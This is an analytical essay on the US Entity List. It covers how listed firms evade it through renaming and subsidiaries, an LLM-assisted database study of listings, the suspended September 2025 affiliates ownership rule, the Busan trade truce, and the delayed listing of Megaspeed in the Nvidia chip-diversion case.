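The traders who supplied Russia exploited a weakness of any list of names. A company can get around the list by changing its name or by buying through a subsidiary that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not listed. For years BIS dealt with this one name at a time. In September 2025 it instead issued a rule that extended listings to firms at least half owned by listed parties. BIS suspended the rule about six weeks later, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, and then added no one to the list until November 2026.

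### New names and unlisted subsidiaries

BIS listed Tenco Technology Company in 2019 for trying to buy American electronics for Iranian weapons. According to Koren and Spicher, Tenco changed its name in 2022 and again in 2024, when it chose names with no obvious connection to the old one. BIS revised the entry both times. In principle the license requirement applies to the company under any name. But until BIS published each new name, an honest distributor could sell to Tenco without recognizing it.

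BIS listed Inspur Group, a large Chinese cloud computing company, on March 2, 2023, but the listing did not cover its subsidiaries. Executives at the American chip designers AMD and Nvidia soon faced questions about their dealings with Inspur, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US adds Chinese entities to export restrictions list, including Inspur units* (2025). In March 2025 BIS listed six of the subsidiaries: four in mainland China and Hong Kong that make or sell electronics, a software company, and Inspur Taiwan. BIS wrote in the Federal Register (2025) that they had helped Inspur develop supercomputers for military use, particularly by acquiring or trying to acquire American items.

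For two years, a supplier could therefore send any of the six subsidiaries ordinary server parts without a license, although country-wide rules still covered the most advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* reports that Inspur used some of the subsidiaries to get around the 2023 listing. A subsidiary could legally buy parts for its own use but not for its parent, and the supplier would have received the same order in either case.

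BIS also listed companies further back in the supply chain. Its *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2025), published on the same day as the Inspur additions, listed 70 more parties. Two of them were electronics companies in Suzhou that "sell products to Chinese companies who supply Entity List parties", including Huawei. Tom's Hardware described the two as Huawei's suppliers, but BIS had described them as selling to Huawei's suppliers. If selling to a listed company's supplier is enough for a listing, thousands of Chinese manufacturers probably qualify, and BIS could not name them all.

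### A database of listings

Researchers have struggled to measure how much of the list consists of such intermediaries because BIS publishes the reasons for listings in scattered notices. Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Graph Theoretic Analysis of Geopolitical Dynamics in the U.S. Entity List*, built a database from 405 Federal Register documents published since 1997. A program extracted the names, aliases and addresses from the tables, then searched each notice's explanatory text for the passages most relevant to each name. A large language model used those passages to identify the reason for the listing and the country the United States ultimately wanted to restrict.

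The last step separates a listed party's location from the target of the listing. In one 2023 notice, BIS listed companies in China, Germany and Russia for supplying drone parts to an already restricted Russian organization. The researchers' instructions made Russia the target for all of them. The same notice added a company in the United Arab Emirates for helping Pakistan's nuclear program, so the target of that listing was Pakistan. When BIS listed a company for its own misconduct, the model labeled the company's home country as the target.

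| Country | Share of cases located there | Share of cases aimed at it | Role index |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 33.2 percent | 24.8 percent | +0.14 |
| Russia | 28.3 percent | 36.9 percent | −0.13 |
| United Arab Emirates | 6.0 percent | 0.8 percent | +0.76 |
| Pakistan | 5.5 percent | 6.1 percent | −0.05 |
| Iran | 3.7 percent | 15.5 percent | −0.61 |

The last column applies Lei and colleagues' Role Skew Index to their overall percentages. If L is the number of listings located in a country and T the number aimed at it, the index is (L − T) / (L + T). A country that served only as a transit point would score 1, and one that appeared only as a target would score −1. The researchers calculate the index from the listings in force at a given time, whereas the figures here are averages over the whole period and hide changes within it. China's score is positive because BIS has listed many Chinese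 companies for supplying other countries, mainly Russia and Iran. The Emirates' score reflects their role as a trading hub.

The researchers also sorted the listings by reason.

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Evasion and help with supply chains | 34.62 percent |
| Conventional weapons and defense | 32.62 percent |
| Weapons of mass destruction and missiles | 13.05 percent |
| Semiconductors and advanced computing | 8.46 percent |
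| Other or unknown | 4.06 percent |
| Human rights and surveillance | 3.61 percent |
| Energy and infrastructure | 2.48 percent |
| Cyber and secure communications | 1.10 percent |

Evasion is the largest category, which supports the argument for a rule that doesn't depend on names. The controversial human rights listings would make up only about 130 of the database's 3,547 additions. But the categories overlap, and the researchers had to choose one for each addition. A Hong Kong trader who bought chips for a Russian missile factory, for example, could belong in any of the first three.

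The database also has 1,192 revisions and 69 removals. The revisions include cases like Tenco's but also corrections of typing errors, so they overstate how often BIS had to follow a company to a new name. The count of removals is too low, since the government took almost 200 Indian organizations off the list in 2000 and 2001 alone. The program presumably missed many of these because the early notices had a different layout. Even with all of them included, additions would outnumber removals by more than ten to one. The voting rules encourage this imbalance by letting any one agency block a removal.

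### The ownership rule of September 2025

The affiliates rule took effect as soon as BIS filed the text, before its publication on September 30, 2025. It extended the restrictions on a listed company to any foreign company owned 50 percent or more by listed parties. The rule also covered companies owned by parties on the Military End-User List or by certain parties under Treasury sanctions.

According to the notice on govinfo, the ownership could be direct or indirect, and BIS added together the shares of several listed owners. For example, if a listed shipbuilder owned 30 percent of a Shenzhen sensor maker and a listed radar company owned 25 percent, their combined share would be 55 percent. Even if the two owners did not coordinate, an American supplier would need a license to send the sensor maker anything that requires a license for its owners. If the radar company sold 6 percent to an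 unlisted investor, the total would fall to 49 percent and the requirement would end.

| Owners of the sensor maker | Share that counts | Covered by the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| One listed company with 60 percent | 60 percent | Yes |
| Two listed companies with 30 and 25 percent | 55 percent | Yes |
| Two listed companies with 30 and 15 percent | 45 percent | No |
| A holding company with 50 percent, itself 60 percent owned by a listed company | 50 percent | Yes |
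| A listed company with 49 percent that also appoints the directors | 49 percent | No |

The holding company in the fourth row is restricted because of its owner, so its whole stake in the sensor maker counts. The rule therefore covers the sensor maker, although the listed company's economic share is only 30 percent, but does not cover the 45 percent share in the row above. BIS copied the half-ownership standard from the Treasury's Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List "to limit the additional burden on the business community" (Federal Register, 2025), since many companies already checked their customers' owners to comply with the SDN rules.

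The burden on exporters was still large. Koren and Spicher cite an estimate that the rule covered 20,000 more companies in China alone, or about sixteen for every Chinese party that Albertson and colleagues found on the list. BIS did not publish the new names, so an exporter could no longer clear a customer just by searching the list. It had to find out who owned the customer, who owned those owners, and whether listed parties together held at least half, then check again when shares changed hands. If the exporter knew that a customer had a listed owner but not how large the stake was, it had to find out or apply for a license.

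Large manufacturers can buy ownership data from commercial databases. A small distributor may have to ask the customer, who has an incentive to report that listed firms own less than 50 percent. Many Chinese private companies publish little about their shareholders, and an investor can hold shares on someone else's behalf. The rule therefore depended partly on the buyer's honesty, a weakness the first Entity List was supposed to remove in 1997.

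The rule also affected partners that had done nothing wrong. If a European company owned 45 percent of a factory in China and a listed company owned the rest, American suppliers would need a license to send parts to the factory. BIS let affiliates apply to have their restrictions changed, but the committee had to decide each case by unanimous vote. If a tenth of the 20,000 Chinese companies applied, it would have 2,000 cases to decide.

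An ownership test also misses some of the companies that matter most. Inspur Group owns only about a third of Inspur Electronic Information, the group's main server maker and one of the six companies that BIS listed in March 2025. The 50 percent test would probably not have covered it, even though a group can direct a company with a minority stake if the other shareholders are small and scattered. The test also does not cover a company that trades under another name, as Tenco did, or a new company that a trader sets up in a relative's name.

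The rule worked best against the simplest kind of evasion, buying through a wholly owned subsidiary. This was also the easiest kind for BIS to stop by adding names to the list, as it did with the subsidiaries of Rosneft and Gazprom. But the rule applied immediately to every subsidiary, including those a listed company set up later, while BIS took two years to name Inspur's.

### Retaliation and the Busan truce

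On October 9, 2025, nine days after BIS published the rule, China's Ministry of Commerce announced broad new export controls on rare earths, metals needed for the magnets in motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. The controls included China's own 50 percent rule, for affiliates of foreign companies on its control lists. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods.

Koren and Spicher treat the Chinese measures as retaliation for the affiliates rule. The order of events supports this view, but the rule was one of several American measures Beijing objected to that year. Officials could hardly have drafted such detailed controls in nine days, so the ministry had probably prepared them earlier and used the rule as the occasion to issue them.

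Trump and Xi met in Busan on October 30. Afterward China suspended its October controls for a year, and the Commerce Department paused its export control actions affecting China and stayed the affiliates rule from November 10, 2025, to November 9, 2026. The rule's text remains in the regulations and takes effect again when the stay ends unless BIS acts. On the day the stay began, BIS also removed a Chinese company and six of its aliases from the list, according to PRIA's *US Removes Chinese Firm from Export Blacklist for Smoother Trade*, a summary of the removal notice.

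The stay did not end the expense for exporters. A company signing a two-year supply contract in early 2026 still needed to know who owned its customer, because the customer might come under restrictions that November. It also had to guess the rule's final terms, because BIS had not yet responded to the public comments on it.

Four days before the stay was due to expire, BIS filed a notice extending it to January 10, 2027. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) gives no reason for the extension or its length, and BIS left the comments for a later rule. A Chinese announcement made the reason clearer. On November 9, China's Ministry of Commerce said it would also extend its suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms by two months, to carry out what the two governments had agreed in their eighth round of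 trade talks (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026)).

The Chinese suspension covered 11 American companies that the ministry had put on its Unreliable Entity List on April 4, 2025, banning them from trading with China and from making new investments there. The exchange was unequal, because China gave temporary relief to 11 companies, and its own firms still had to apply for permission to deal with them, while the United States held off restricting about 20,000. China had also listed the 11 almost six months before BIS wrote the affiliates rule, so the listings were not a response to it. China's suspension of its rare earth controls was worth far more to American manufacturers.

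### Thirteen months without additions

BIS also added no names to the list between October 2025 and late November 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal 2026). The gap was already the longest since 2008 when Koren and Spicher measured it on June 26, 2026. At the earlier average of one round every 35 days, BIS would have made about eleven rounds of additions over the whole gap.

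China did not pause its own listings in the same way. In June 2026 it added ten American entities with military links, including Aveox, to its export control list, which bars Chinese exporters from sending them any dual-use goods (Xiong (2026), in *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list*).

The pause mattered for enforcement as well as diplomacy. Six of the seven export enforcement actions that the United States had taken in 2026 by late June concerned violations of Entity List restrictions, according to Koren and Spicher. Those cases rest on names that BIS published in earlier years. If BIS stops publishing names, investigators will have fewer such violations to pursue in later years, even if smuggling increases.

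### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents out computing power for training AI models and was one of Nvidia's largest chip customers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), Commerce began investigating it in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring possible diversion of sensitive chips. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

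BIS could have listed the company then but waited 17 months. The license requirement took effect on November 23, 2026, two days before formal publication, according to IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026).

Bot Mutiny names the seven companies.

| Location on the list | Companies |
|---|---|
| Singapore | Megaspeed International, Swiftdata, Apex Enterprise Solutions |
| Malaysia | MSFusion, Speedmatrix, PT Megaspeed International |
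| Thailand | Megaspeed (Thailand) |

BIS had to name each of them because the affiliates rule was suspended. It also listed "7Road International" as an alias of the Singapore and Thai Megaspeed companies. Senator Tom Cotton had described Megaspeed as a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government, when he asked Commerce to investigate Megaspeed in October 2025 (swark.today's *Senator Cotton Requests Investigation into Megaspeed for Skirting U.S. Export Laws* (2025)). The entry for PT Megaspeed International may confuse exporters because BIS filed it under Malaysia, although "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian limited company.

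Apex is a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Liang (2026) reported in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* that Apex's registered address is a Singapore office building that Alibaba leases with Lazada, its online shopping company. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous", denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips, and promised to pursue all legal avenues. Changji Esquel Textile's failed lawsuit suggests that American courts will offer it little help. BIS did not mention Alibaba in its notice. Even with the affiliates rule in force, listing Apex would not have restricted Alibaba, because the rule applied to companies that a listed party owned, not to its owners.

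The listing did less to keep advanced chips from these seven companies than the headlines suggested, because American rules already required a license to send such chips to any company with an ultimate parent in China, including Apex. Four days before the listing took effect, BIS had also begun requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies with American parents. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires a license for chips going to data centers anywhere that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or with a parent there. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online retailers, are exempt.

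For the seven companies, the listing mainly added a presumption of denial and extended the license requirement to everything else subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), such as older chips, replacement parts and cables. It also gave suppliers other than Nvidia a clear reason to stop selling to Megaspeed, which they had lacked before the listing. It did not take away the chips Megaspeed already had or forbid the company to rent them out.

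The remote access rule partly replaces the suspended affiliates rule, which required exporters to add up shareholdings. Exporters instead have to find out where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, which is usually easier, and the new rule applies whether or not BIS has listed the parent. But it covers only advanced chips, so an unlisted subsidiary of a listed shipbuilder can still buy American sensors without a license. BIS also threatened to use the Entity List against foreigners who help others evade the new rule, so it expects to still need to list parties by name.

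Singapore's position shows how much a listing depends on other governments. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore does not enforce American export controls but doesn't want companies to use the country to get around them. According to IANS, he said Singapore had asked the United States for information about the case but had not received all of it. The chips Megaspeed bought had gone to other countries without entering Singapore, which made it harder for Singaporean officials to find out who was using them. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged it when BIS listed it.

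### A bargaining asset or a lapse in enforcement

The dates support the view that the administration has used the list as a bargaining tool. BIS suspended the affiliates rule within two weeks of the Busan summit and removed a Chinese company from the list on the same day. The two governments extended their suspensions on the same day and for the same two months. Commerce also held back listings that the interagency committee had approved, according to Reuters' sources. On this view, the government lost little, because it kept the power to restrict thousands of companies at short notice and the threat helped keep rare earths flowing to American factories.

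The threat works only if Beijing believes Washington will carry it out. That is plausible for the affiliates rule, which will come back into force on January 10, 2027, unless BIS acts to stop it. But delaying an individual listing gives the company time to stock up, rename itself or find other suppliers, so the listing may have no effect by the time BIS makes it.

The truce also does not explain the whole pause. BIS listed nobody from any country for thirteen months, although much of its earlier work had little to do with Beijing. One of the March 2025 rules added 70 parties, including 19 in Pakistan that were all listed for work on that country's nuclear or missile programs. A truce with China gave BIS no obvious reason to stop listing Pakistani traders. Some of the networks run through Hong Kong, and BIS may have preferred not to list only part of a network, but that can hardly account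 for every case.

The Megaspeed case is the main evidence for a lapse in enforcement. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, summarizes a New York Times article of November 9, which reported that Commerce halted its inquiry in 2025 and passed the case to the Justice Department. Nvidia's general counsel had reportedly contacted the investigators and cited a senior Commerce official's consent. Commerce officials denied that this official had told investigators to share information with Nvidia or had interfered in the inquiry. The Financial Times and other outlets also reported that Commerce had delayed the listing, according to *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (吳, 2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell challenged the department's handling of restrictions on the company.

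The two departments issued a joint statement on November 17 to correct what they called inaccurate reporting. It does not settle the matter, because the last date it gives for the case is June 2025 and the press reports concern later events. BIS listed Megaspeed six days after the statement, while the scandal was still in the news.

The departments could answer that they were enforcing the controls through prosecutions. They said that the administration had charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips, and that Commerce's penalties had reached a record. Prosecutors sometimes have good reason to delay a listing, because it warns the suspects. That reason hardly applied to Megaspeed, since agents had already visited the company and questioned its chief executive. A criminal case also gives other suppliers no instruction to stop selling. As with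 the radio modules that went to Iran, companies that relied on the list had no warning while the government built its case.

The suspension of the affiliates rule looks like a bargain, because its dates and terms match China's. The lack of listings outside China looks more like neglect, or at least an unexplained decision. The seven additions in November, which ended the pause, fit either reading because BIS listed none of them under China, although one belonged to Alibaba.
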